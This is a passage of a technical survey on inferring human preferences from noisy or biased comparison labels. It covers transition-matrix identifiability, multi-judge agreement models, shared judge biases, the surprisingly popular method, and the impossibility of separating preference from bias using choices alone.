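Unequal flip rates can reverse the ranking. If judges who intend B choose A by mistake 20% of the time and judges who intend A never make a mistake, an observed 55% for A means only 44% intended A. If the rates differ because of the answers' positions on the screen, showing each pair equally often in both orders averages them to (ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2 in each direction. This protects the ranking from flips that don't depend on the answers' content, but not from flips towards the longer answer.

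### Substitutes for anchors

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (Xia et al., 2019) proposes the T-revision method, which trains a classifier on the noisy labels and builds a provisional transition matrix from the items that most resemble anchors. It then adds an adjustable correction to the matrix and trains the correction and the classifier together, using held-out noisy labels to decide when to stop.

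Xia and colleagues report better classifiers, but their procedure doesn't identify the matrix. A flip rate of 10% with a clean rate of 75% gives the same observed rate, 70%, as a flip rate of 20% with a clean rate of 83%, and held-out labels can't distinguish the two either. With more than two labels, small errors in the matrix can also change which true label appears most probable. In their five-label example, changing two entries by a total of 2% is enough to do this.

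Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, prove that the transition matrix can be recovered without anchors when there are at least three labels. If judges choose among answers A, B and C, the three clean probabilities for a question are a point in a triangle whose corners represent unanimity. The transition matrix maps this triangle onto a smaller one that contains all the observed probabilities. The smaller triangle's corners are the columns of the matrix, so finding the triangle is equivalent to finding the matrix.

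Many triangles enclose the observed points. Li and colleagues choose the one with the smallest area, or the smallest volume when there are more than three labels. This choice is correct if the clean probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". With three labels, this means that the region spanned by the clean points contains the largest circle that fits inside the original triangle, and a second condition excludes rotated triangles that would fit equally well. The points must reach the sides of the original triangle but not necessarily its corners.

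For example, it is enough to have questions on which nobody wants C and the judges split 70/30, in favour of A on some questions and B on others, along with similar questions for the other two pairs. No question is unanimous, so there are no anchors. But for each answer there must be a question on which nobody wants it, and the observed answer shares can't show whether this is true, because label noise has already changed them.

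The method can work well when the condition is plausible. In one test, Li and colleagues gave 45% of the images in a ten-class dataset the label of a particular wrong class. Their method classified 89% of test images correctly, compared with 79% for T-revision. For comparisons between two answers, however, the condition is no weaker than the anchor assumption, because the triangle becomes a line from 0 to 1 and the clean rates must reach both ends. The shortest line that contains the observed rates runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives ρ = 0.2 again.

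Another substitute is a formula for the clean probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that noisy labels identify the transition matrix if the log-odds of the true labels are a linear function of known features and no feature is redundant. The Bradley–Terry model can play a similar role in comparisons. Suppose that A beats B in 70% of judgements, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 82%. If the flip rate is ρ, the clean odds for a pair with observed rate q are (q − ρ)/(1 − q − ρ). Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C, so

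((0.7 − ρ) / (0.3 − ρ))² = (0.82 − ρ) / (0.18 − ρ)

This simplifies to ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.09, so ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. If we discard 0.9, the mirror solution, the flip rate is 10% and the clean rate for A over B is 75%, even though no pair is an anchor.

The result is fragile. If we keep the first two observed rates at 70% and vary only the third, the same calculation gives:

| A beats C | Flip rate | Clean rate for A over B |
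|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 80% | 15% | 79% |
| 82% | 10% | 75% |
| 84% | 2% | 71% |

Unlimited data would determine the third rate exactly, but the inferred flip rate would still depend on the formula. If the disturbances in judges' perceptions are Gaussian instead of Gumbel, an observed rate of 82% implies a flip rate of about 13%.

Flips don't have to be involved. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention judges pay to that pair, plus a default tendency. If judges pay about a tenth less attention to A versus C than to the other two pairs, the model produces 70%, 70% and 82% with no flips and no default tendency.

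Three answers can't test the model, because the three observed rates are only enough to determine its three unknowns, two score differences and ρ. Four answers give six rates and four unknowns, which leaves two checks. A failed check would show that some assumption is wrong but not which one. Xing found cyclic inconsistencies larger than sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce these inconsistencies. A constant flip rate would cause some inconsistency, and so would uneven attention.

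Researchers nonetheless use this approach on real judgements. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare the electronic structures of crystals and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward with a symmetric flip rate. They estimated that about 5% of 3,504 labels were reversed, whereas 21% of the votes disagreed with a standard numerical score. In a separate set of comparisons, 44 of the 45 pairs of experts agreed more than they would have if each expert had followed the score with independent errors. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score does not capture.

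This is a good argument against random error, but it doesn't distinguish shared insight from shared bias. The flip rate covers only errors that don't depend on content, so it could still be 5% if all the experts favoured some irrelevant feature of the diagrams.

### When flips depend on content

Suppose that 40% of judges want A and the rest want B, but half of those who want B vote for A because it is longer. Then the flip rates are ρ₋ = 0.5 and ρ₊ = 0, and A receives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the votes even though most judges want B. On another question, where the answers are equally long, both flip rates may be zero, so anchors from that question would not help us estimate the flip rates on this one.

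*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) classifies noise models by what the flip rate may depend on. The rate is constant in random classification noise, while in Massart noise it varies from question to question, usually with an upper limit below one half. If the rate on each question is the same in both directions and below one half, every majority is still correct. But the strengths of different majorities are no longer comparable, which can cause errors in a model that combines them.

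Xing gives an example based on attention in which people rank A above B above C, and the majority judgement is correct for every pair. A beats B and C in about 60% of judgements each, while B beats C in about 88%, because the difference between B and C is easier to see. The fitted Bradley–Terry model still ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

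If flip rates can also differ by direction on each question, neither the transition matrix nor the majority preference on any question is identified, even when ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. For example, a recorded rate of 70% for A is consistent with a clean rate of only 10% if 79% of those who intend A and 69% of those who intend B record A (0.079 + 0.621 = 0.70). With suitable flip rates, any clean rate strictly between 0 and 1 can fit.

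The problem remains with more options. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) give a three-label example in which the observed shares are 25%, 45% and 30%. One transition matrix implies clean shares of about 18%, 59% and 23%, and another 13%, 70% and 17%. They show that identifying the clean shares among three possible labels takes at least five labels per item. Because collecting that many from annotators would be expensive, they generate the extra labels from those of similar items, assuming that annotators tend to label similar items alike.

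Other remedies assume limits on how the flips can depend on content. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists several such assumptions, including that flip rates have an upper limit and that flips depend on separate parts of an item. It notes that these assumptions are hard to verify with noisy data alone.

Their own method relies on how the items arose. In photographs of house numbers, the true digit helps cause the image, so images of the same digit tend to form clusters, which the method can find without using the labels. This doesn't carry over to preferences, because the judge's preference is a response to two answers that already exist. Clusters among the answers might separate long ones from short ones, but they wouldn't show which kind people want.

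*MIND* (2026) assumes that each item's transition matrix is a weighted combination of a few basic matrices, one for each type of error. The proof of identifiability needs "mode anchors", whose role for types of error is similar to that of anchor points for labels. The raw data may not contain any, so *MIND* argues that the neural network learns an internal representation in which they exist. But the fact that a network can arrange items this way isn't evidence that it has found the true types of error. For human feedback, someone would still have to show that one of those types was, say, a bias towards length.

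### Target features and spoiler features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for content effects in a widely used dataset of 160,800 human comparisons, which Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They defined helpfulness and harmlessness as target features, which developers want a reward model to learn, and 17 others, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, as spoiler features, which it might learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had. The researchers then regressed a reward model's scores on the features, holding the prompt constant.

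After training on the human comparisons, the reward model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, other features being equal. Eloquence added 0.81 points. Before that training, the figures were −0.85 and 1.40. The reward model therefore does respond to eloquence, which is not one of its intended targets, but it responded more strongly before the training, so the effect can't simply be a measure of the annotators' bias.

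Revel and colleagues also had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed, the odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the human choice rose by 12% to 13% when the chosen text became less positive or the rejected text became more positive. This is more direct evidence that tone affects the scores, although the effect is modest.

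On 26% of pairs, the trained reward model preferred the text that the human had rejected. Where the reward model disagreed with the human both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed with the human both times. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the dataset. The two language models may instead share a bias. The 26% figure can't distinguish between these explanations because it takes the human choices as ground truth. The division into targets and spoilers is also a normative assumption, since eloquence is part of the intended preference for a user who wants well-written answers.

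### Assuming that corruption is rare

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow contamination to take any form but assume that it affects few comparisons. They give each comparison i its own perturbation, δᵢ:

P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)

If the perturbations were unrestricted, any reward could fit any set of labels under this model. Bukharin and colleagues therefore assume that at most s of the n perturbations are non-zero and that none exceeds a fixed size. Their method, R3M, fits the reward and the perturbations together, with a penalty proportional to the size of each perturbation. The penalty keeps a perturbation at zero unless the fitted reward explains its label badly.

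If s of the n comparisons have corrupted labels, a theorem bounds the squared error in the estimated rewards by a constant times s/n, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. When s grows more slowly than n, s/n goes to zero and the estimates converge to the true rewards. If 30% of labels are corrupted, s/n stays at 0.3 however many comparisons we collect, and the theorem no longer guarantees recovery. The theorem fits a few malicious annotators or occasional gross errors much better than it fits a preference for length, which can affect every pair of answers that differ in length.

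When most judges share a bias, the method can increase the error. In the running example, suppose that length alone raises A's share of the votes from the true 50% to 70%. The fitted reward explains the votes for B badly, so the method treats them as outliers, even though they come from the judges who resisted the bias. With a penalty weight of 0.5 on each perturbation, it estimates a clean rate of 79% for A, which is further from the true rate than the raw votes are.

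Bukharin and colleagues' experiments mostly test cases in which the correct labels have a clear advantage. In simulated robot tasks, they generated labels from a known reward and added errors. On one task with heavy random noise, a robot trained with their method achieved 65% of the return from training with the true reward, compared with 36% for standard training. When they reversed the labels on the comparisons with the largest differences in reward, their method achieved 21% on another task at the highest error rate, compared with 9% for standard training.

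They also obtained better results than standard training on two language tasks, as judged by the language model Claude 3, and suggest that the human data probably contain a small percentage of corrupted labels. The inference is weaker here because the reward is not known. If Claude shares the annotators' biases, discounting the dissenting labels could raise Claude's rating of the model without bringing the model closer to what people want.

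### Knowing where the bias lies

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a learner that doesn't know which comparisons are contaminated, and argues that finding them would solve the problem. The argument uses two worlds whose rewards differ only on a "hard" subset of questions, where the better answer in one world is the worse one in the other. On these questions, the label favours the better answer with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. On all other questions, the labels are coin flips.

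Gaikwad derives a lower bound on the value a learner loses by not knowing which world it is in. The bound decreases as the number of queries grows. A second theorem concerns a "calibration oracle", which reveals whether a question belongs to the hard subset. Gaikwad claims that a learner that asks only about such questions can identify the world after a limited number of queries.

The definitions don't support this. Let ε = 0.2, and apply them to a hard question on which people want A in the first world and B in the second:

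| | People want A | People want B |
|---|---|---|
| Label favours the better answer | 70% | 30% |
| Label favours A | 70% | 70% |

The reward and the label bias both reverse, and the two reversals cancel. The worlds therefore produce the same distribution of labels, so no number of queries can distinguish them. The proofs mistakenly treat the first row of the table as the data. A learner sees which answer the label favours, but not whether that answer is better.

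This changes both theorems. Let γ be the value at stake on the hard questions, and suppose that these make up 5% of all questions and that ε = 0.1. According to Gaikwad's formula, the lower limit on the loss falls below 0.5% of γ after 1,000 queries. But if there are two possible answers and the rewards simply change sign between the two worlds, the loss in the worse world is at least half of γ after any number of queries, so the published limit is valid but far too low. According to the second theorem, about 4,600 queries, on average, will reduce the loss to 1% of γ if the oracle is available. But the oracle doesn't help, because it reveals where the labels are biased but not in which direction.

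We can repair the calculation by letting labels favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. The observed rates then differ, and asking about the hard questions does save queries. But the labels are now right more often than wrong, so the result is about how much data we need to detect a weak signal and no longer applies to feedback that usually favours the worse answer.

Gaikwad suggests several ways to build an approximate oracle, such as flagging questions on which two preference models disagree. This might locate unusual feedback, but it wouldn't show which model was right. Gaikwad also suggests measuring the size of the bias with "held out adjudicated comparisons", meaning comparisons whose correct answer someone has established separately. These would supply the missing information. If the bias has the same direction on all the hard questions, a single correctly adjudicated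 comparison from that subset would be an anchor, enough to tell the two worlds apart once there are enough ordinary labels to see which answer is more common.

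## Using several judgements of the same question in place of anchors

Even if nobody knows the right answer to any question, we can learn something about judges' accuracy from how often they agree. Two careful judges will often agree because both are usually right, while a careless judge will agree with either of them less often. If judges make their errors independently, these rates of agreement can be enough to work out each judge's accuracy.

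Using several judgements in place of anchors only makes sense if the judges are all trying to report the same thing. Suppose the 70% in the running example is an average over many pairs of answers, where A is the longer answer in each pair. Suppose also that each pair has a right answer, the one people want, and that several judges vote on every pair.

### Three judges with symmetric errors

A vote counts as +1 if it is for the longer answer and −1 if it is for the shorter one, and the right answer is coded the same way. A judge's c is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. It is also the average product of the judge's vote and the right answer.

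Now multiply two judges' votes:

vote₁ × vote₂ = (vote₁ × right answer) × (vote₂ × right answer)

This holds because the square of the right answer is always 1. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the average of the product on the left is c₁c₂. We can observe that average without knowing any right answers. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this to estimate the accuracy of crude labelling rules quickly.

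Suppose that the average products for three judges are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, which means that they agree on 62%, 56% and 54% of pairs. Then

c₁c₂ = 0.24, c₁c₃ = 0.12, c₂c₃ = 0.08

c₁² = (0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36

If we take the positive root, c₁ is 0.6, c₂ is 0.4 and c₃ is 0.2, so the judges are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If the first judge picks the longer answer on 70% of pairs, the correction for flips from the previous section implies that the longer answer is the right one on about 83% of pairs. We can test the model by checking whether the other two judges pick the longer answer on 63% and 57% of pairs, as it predicts.

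The negative root fits equally well and gives accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40%, with the longer answer right on 17% of pairs. This is the mirror solution from the previous section. Fu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the votes are better than random on average.

Two judges give only one product. A product of 0.24 fits accuracies of 80% and 70%, but also 90% and 65%. If errors are symmetric, the judges' individual voting rates can supply the missing information, unless the longer answer is right exactly half the time. If the error rates can differ by direction, two judges are not enough, even if both have the same error rates:

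| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is right | 50% | 80% |
| Judge picks it when it is right | 90% | 80% |
| Judge picks it when it is wrong | 50% | 30% |
| One judge picks it | 70% | 70% |
| Two judges both pick it | 53% | 53% |
| Exactly one of three judges picks it | 20.1% | 16.5% |

With two judges, the longer answer could be right on anywhere from 31% to 92% of pairs, even if we assume that judges are more likely to pick it when it is right. Adding a third judge lets us tell these possibilities apart.

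### The Dawid–Skene model and Kruskal's theorem

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) is the general version of this approach. It gives each judge a separate transition matrix and allows any number of possible answers. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (Yu, Ding and Bach, 2022) extends models of this family. These models treat the true label as a hidden variable and assume that the votes are independent given that label. Analysts then look for the parameters that make the observed votes most probable.

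A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s gives conditions under which the votes determine those parameters. It uses a measure now known as the Kruskal rank, which is the largest number k such that any k rows of a matrix are linearly independent. A judge's transition matrix has one row for each possible right answer. If there are K possible right answers, each of which is sometimes right, the votes of three judges determine all three matrices and how often each answer is right, provided that

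rank₁ + rank₂ + rank₃ ≥ 2K + 2

The names of the answers can still be swapped, so the mirror problem remains. With two possible answers, the ranks must add up to six. A judge whose votes depend at all on the right answer has rank 2, and a judge who guesses has rank 1. Three judges therefore meet the condition exactly when none of them guesses.

In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) apply the theorem to noisy labels. They call a label informative if its transition matrix has full rank, and prove that three independent, informative labels with the same matrix are necessary and sufficient to identify that matrix. Nguyen and colleagues find that five judgements per item are needed when there are three possible labels, because they do not assume that the labels are informative. With two possible labels, both results require three judgements.

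Liu and colleagues state their result for a single item, but it doesn't solve the problem of flips that depend on content, because Kruskal's theorem applies only if the right answer varies. Suppose we show one pair of answers to a thousand judges, the right answer is the same for everyone, and each judge independently picks A with probability 70%. In about 34% of groups of three judges, all three will pick A. We'd see the same results if A were right and judges erred 30% of the time, or if B were right and length misled 70% of them.

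If the right answer varies between users, and three judges assess what each user wants, the votes are more informative. Liu and colleagues give an example in which A is right with probability 70%, and judges err 10% of the time when it is right and about 23% of the time when it isn't. A single judge still picks A 70% of the time, but all three now pick A for 51% of users. (Three judgements by the same person are not a substitute, because they can repeat that person's lasting tastes and errors.)

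We also need to know how many hidden classes there are. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes this as crucial to Kruskal's approach. A model with two classes would be wrong if people want both answers equally on some pairs. Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that the parameters are identified. The paper cites a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations, which has 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities. Its parameters are still not identified, because the set of distributions it can produce has only 13 dimensions.

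### Using similar questions instead of more judges

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) takes extra labels from similar items, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Its clusterability condition requires each item and its two nearest neighbours to share a true label, although nobody has to know that label. The paper measures nearness using a neural network's internal representation of the items.

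The three noisy labels then serve as three judges. Zhu and colleagues assume that the labels' errors are independent given the true label. They prove that the frequencies of single labels, pairs and triples determine the transition matrix if it is invertible and each true label is more likely to be recorded correctly than as any particular wrong label.

They checked the condition on two standard sets of photographs. When they trained the network on clean labels, over 99.8% of the triples shared a true label. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the figure fell to about 80% for the set with ten classes and 68% for the set with a hundred.

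Even so, the method worked well on the harder dataset. With 40% of the labels wrong, it classified 62% of test images correctly, compared with 41% for standard training and 40% for T-revision, the previous section's method, which starts from approximate anchors. On the ten-class dataset, it scored 85%, about the same as T-revision. Zhu and colleagues also paid crowd workers to relabel 50,000 photographs. Training on these labels gave 90.6% accuracy with their method and 83.5% without correction, though the best other method reached 90.4%.

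It is less clear that this would work for preferences. If one worker mislabels a photograph of a cat, another worker is not much more likely to mislabel a similar photograph. But two comparisons may be neighbours because each is between a long, flattering answer and a short, blunt one. Judges are then likely to make the same mistake on both, so the errors aren't independent and the method can return the shared mistake as the true label.

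### A bias that all judges share

The same problem can arise when several people judge the same question. Suppose the three judges from the earlier example all judge by how good an answer looks, and the better-looking answer is the right one on 80% of pairs. The judges make independent mistakes about which answer looks better, and identify the better-looking one 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The observed frequencies are all the same as before, so the method again returns accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, and again estimates that the longer answer is right on 83% of pairs. The model fits perfectly, but its estimates describe which answer looks better instead of which is better. The first judge picks the right answer only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the other two do so 62% and 56% of the time. If the worse answer looks better only when it is longer, the longer answer is right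 on 63% of pairs.

With enough judges of this kind, we could tell which answer looks better on almost every pair. We would then be nearly certain of every label, even though 20% of them would be wrong. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority vote of many better-than-chance judges is very likely to be right if their errors are independent given the right answer. The theorem does not apply here because these judges' errors are not independent in that sense.

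*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for images with several tags. Noisy tags for "blue" and "dolphin" can reveal the error rates of the tag "sea" if they are independent given whether the image shows the sea. Otherwise, the three tags are not enough to determine those rates.

Shared errors also seem to be common in practice. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) finds that if people's estimates had no systematic error, the crowd would have a much larger advantage over its members than the data show. In its experiments, the crowd beat most of its members less than 70% of the time. Model-generated labels may have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues warn that adding more of them is likely to introduce dependence, because the models are trained in similar ways.

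A bias that only some judges share can be just as misleading. Suppose that two judges respond to looks and a third responds to merit, each with 80% accuracy about the quality they respond to. The average product is 0.36 for the two looks judges and 0.216 for either looks judge paired with the merit judge. Solving the equations gives the looks judges an accuracy of 80% and the merit judge an accuracy of 68%. The merit judge's true accuracy is 80% and the looks judges' is 68%, so we would give the least weight to the best judge.

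With a fourth judge, we can test whether a single hidden variable explains the votes. If it does, and errors are symmetric, then

(c₁c₂)(c₃c₄) = (c₁c₃)(c₂c₄)

If two judges respond to looks and two to merit, the left side is 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13 and the right side is 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.05, so we reject the model. But we can't tell from the data which two judges respond to merit, because the two groups are symmetrical. If all four judges respond only to looks, the equation holds, so the test doesn't detect that they are ignoring merit.

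To expose a bias that every judge shares, we need evidence that depends on merit in some other way. A developer could run the code in an answer, check its citations, or have specialists decide which answer is better in a sample of pairs. If the specialists are right, about 100 pairs would probably be enough to show that the first judge's accuracy is closer to 68% than to 80%.

### Asking judges to predict other people's answers

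Another option is to ask each judge both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, do this and choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. A minority said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec distinguishes this pattern from noise because some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority's error, because the two sides were about equally confident.

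Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence can't settle such questions in general, even with an infinite number of perfectly rational respondents. Their proof shows that any answer could have produced the same votes and confidence levels. They illustrate it with two simplified questions, the second being whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
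| Would vote yes if yes were right | 95% | 67% |
| Would vote yes if no were right | 67% | 17% |
| Initial probability that yes is right | 58% | 33% |
| Actually vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Respondents know the first three rows and update the initial probability using their own private evidence. On both questions, those who vote yes end up 67% confident and those who vote no end up 83% confident. An analyst who sees only votes and confidence therefore cannot tell the two questions apart.

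Respondents aren't sure which answer is right, so they predict a share of yes votes between the shares in the first two rows. The actual share is whichever of those two goes with the right answer. Under the model, an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, so the average prediction underestimates the right answer's share. Prelec and colleagues prove that this always holds for ideal respondents choosing between two answers, unless everyone votes for the right one.

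The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 items, including questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. On the 290 items that also had confidence measurements, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

The surprisingly popular method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so rarely overturned the majority. Art professionals tended to underestimate prices because they knew that expensive works are rare. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected for this by needing only about 25% of the votes to judge a work expensive.

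The method might also correct a shared bias towards length. Suppose judges know that 90% of people would pick A if it were better, and that 70% would pick it for its length even if B were better. Their average prediction of A's share will be between 70% and 90%. If A actually gets 70%, B is more popular than predicted, so the method correctly picks B. The three-judge method can't make this correction.

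However, the method works only if the judges know about the bias. If they wrongly believe that A would get 70% of the votes if it were better and 30% if it were worse, they will predict a vote share between those figures. A's actual 70% then exceeds the prediction, which makes A surprisingly popular, and the method selects the biased majority's answer. The votes and predictions don't show whether the judges' beliefs about the bias are correct.

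The method also requires the question to have a right answer, because it treats the votes as evidence about that answer. Judges may share a standard for whether a proof is valid or a legal memo is accurate, and then the method could reasonably be applied to evaluations as well as facts. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it from single answers to rankings, but still assumes that a true ranking exists.

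On matters of taste, the method can choose an option that most people don't want. Suppose that 70% of people want A, 30% want B, and everyone reports their preference honestly, but people expect 80% to want A. The method would choose B only because people overestimated how many others want A. In the art studies, Prelec and colleagues also asked respondents whether they liked each work and how many others would like it, but did not use those answers in the paper.

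Predictions of other people's answers can still help when people have a motive to misreport their tastes. Prelec's earlier "Bayesian truth serum" rewards people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Under its assumptions, honesty earns the highest expected score, so judges have a reason to report what they believe they want. The method can't correct judges who are sincerely mistaken about what they want.

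## Why choices alone do not separate preference from bias

To correct people's mistakes about what they want, we need to know how those mistakes arise. We might learn this by watching people choose in many different situations. For instance, if a judge picks the longer answer only when tired, tiredness looks like a source of error. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from behaviour, have studied how much this approach can reveal.

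In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the most general negative result. They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, or state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every state. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias.

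A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the entire policy. More observation can't help, because the observer can already predict every action.

Their first theorem is that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy π. Since p(R) = π for every R, the identified set contains every reward function.

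Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Some, like the unknown constant in Bradley–Terry scores, don't affect what the person prefers. Two rewards can also lead to the same best policy in one environment, but if we know that the person chooses optimally, we can tell the rewards apart by watching the person in enough environments. When we don't know how well the person chooses, more environments may not help, and a machine that acts on its best guess risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

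### A judge who is sometimes tired

Suppose one judge compares A and B many times. She is tired for 70% of the judgements, and when tired she always picks A, the longer answer. When rested, she picks B. We then know what she picks in each state, not only that she picks A 70% of the time.

The table compares five explanations that predict exactly the same choices. The obvious one is that she wants B but chooses by length when tired. The last column gives the answer that would serve her best if that row's explanation were true.

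| Account | Rewards when tired | Rewards when rested | Planner | Best answer (tired, rested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B 1 | Higher reward when rested, longer answer when tired | B, B |
| Reversed | A 0, B −1 | A 0, B −1 | Lower reward when rested, longer answer when tired | A, A |
| Indifferent | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A when tired, B when rested, whatever the rewards | Either, either |
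| Greedy | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | Higher reward | A, B |
| Anti-greedy | A −1, B 0 | A 0, B −1 | Lower reward | B, A |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate, and we can construct them for any policy. The indifferent planner has the policy built in, so it needs no reward. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is the negative of the greedy one.

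Any other account of the choices can be reversed too. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible with the policy whenever (p, R) is. If the judge's choices fit with someone who wants B and is fairly good at getting it, they fit equally well with someone who wants to avoid B and is bad at avoiding it.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. The indifferent and anti-greedy accounts look contrived, so we might expect this rule to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps:

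1. No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy, because a short instruction, "apply p to R", turns the pair into the policy.
2. The degenerate pairs are barely more complex than the policy. For the indifferent pair, take the program for the policy, add an instruction to ignore the reward, and set the reward to zero. The other two also take only a few extra instructions. All three are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.
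3. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).
4. The pair that we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The first three steps depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the program for the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and the program for every competing pair is pages long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the operations they use add at most a small constant to the length of a program. Given such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are at most that constant more complex than the simplest pair, and that reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most the same constant. But how small the constant has to be is a matter of intuition.

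Even a small constant can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. Ten bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Depending on the language, a prior could therefore strongly favour either the true account or its reverse, and no amount of data would change the odds between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann state the fourth step as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A reasonable account of a person must specify the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The account must also answer questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational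 in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. The answers can't be read off the policy, so a reasonable account contains information that isn't in the policy.

This is plausible for a real person, but it isn't clearly true of the tired judge, whose length bias takes only a line or two to describe. Rejecting the fourth step still wouldn't solve the problem, because even if the length-bias account were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple and would support the other answer in both states.

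Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because its planner only has to run the policy. If we penalise only complex rewards, the indifferent pair is simplest because its reward is zero, and if we penalise only complex planners, the greedy pair is simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. The reversed pair would also meet it, since its planner and reward are each about as complex as the originals.

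### Where the missing information could come from

Most people would reject the reversed account immediately, because hardly anyone tries to get the worse answer. We could include this in a prior over planners, which a Bayesian needs anyway, since the probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners. Suppose we start out 95% confident in the length-bias account and 5% confident in its reverse. Both accounts predict every choice equally well, so after a million choices our confidence will be unchanged, and our conclusion will depend entirely on the prior, sensible as it may be.

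We could also look for evidence about how the mind works. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. These explanations give her opposite rewards. If we could read Alice's decision procedure and saw that it used only the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money.

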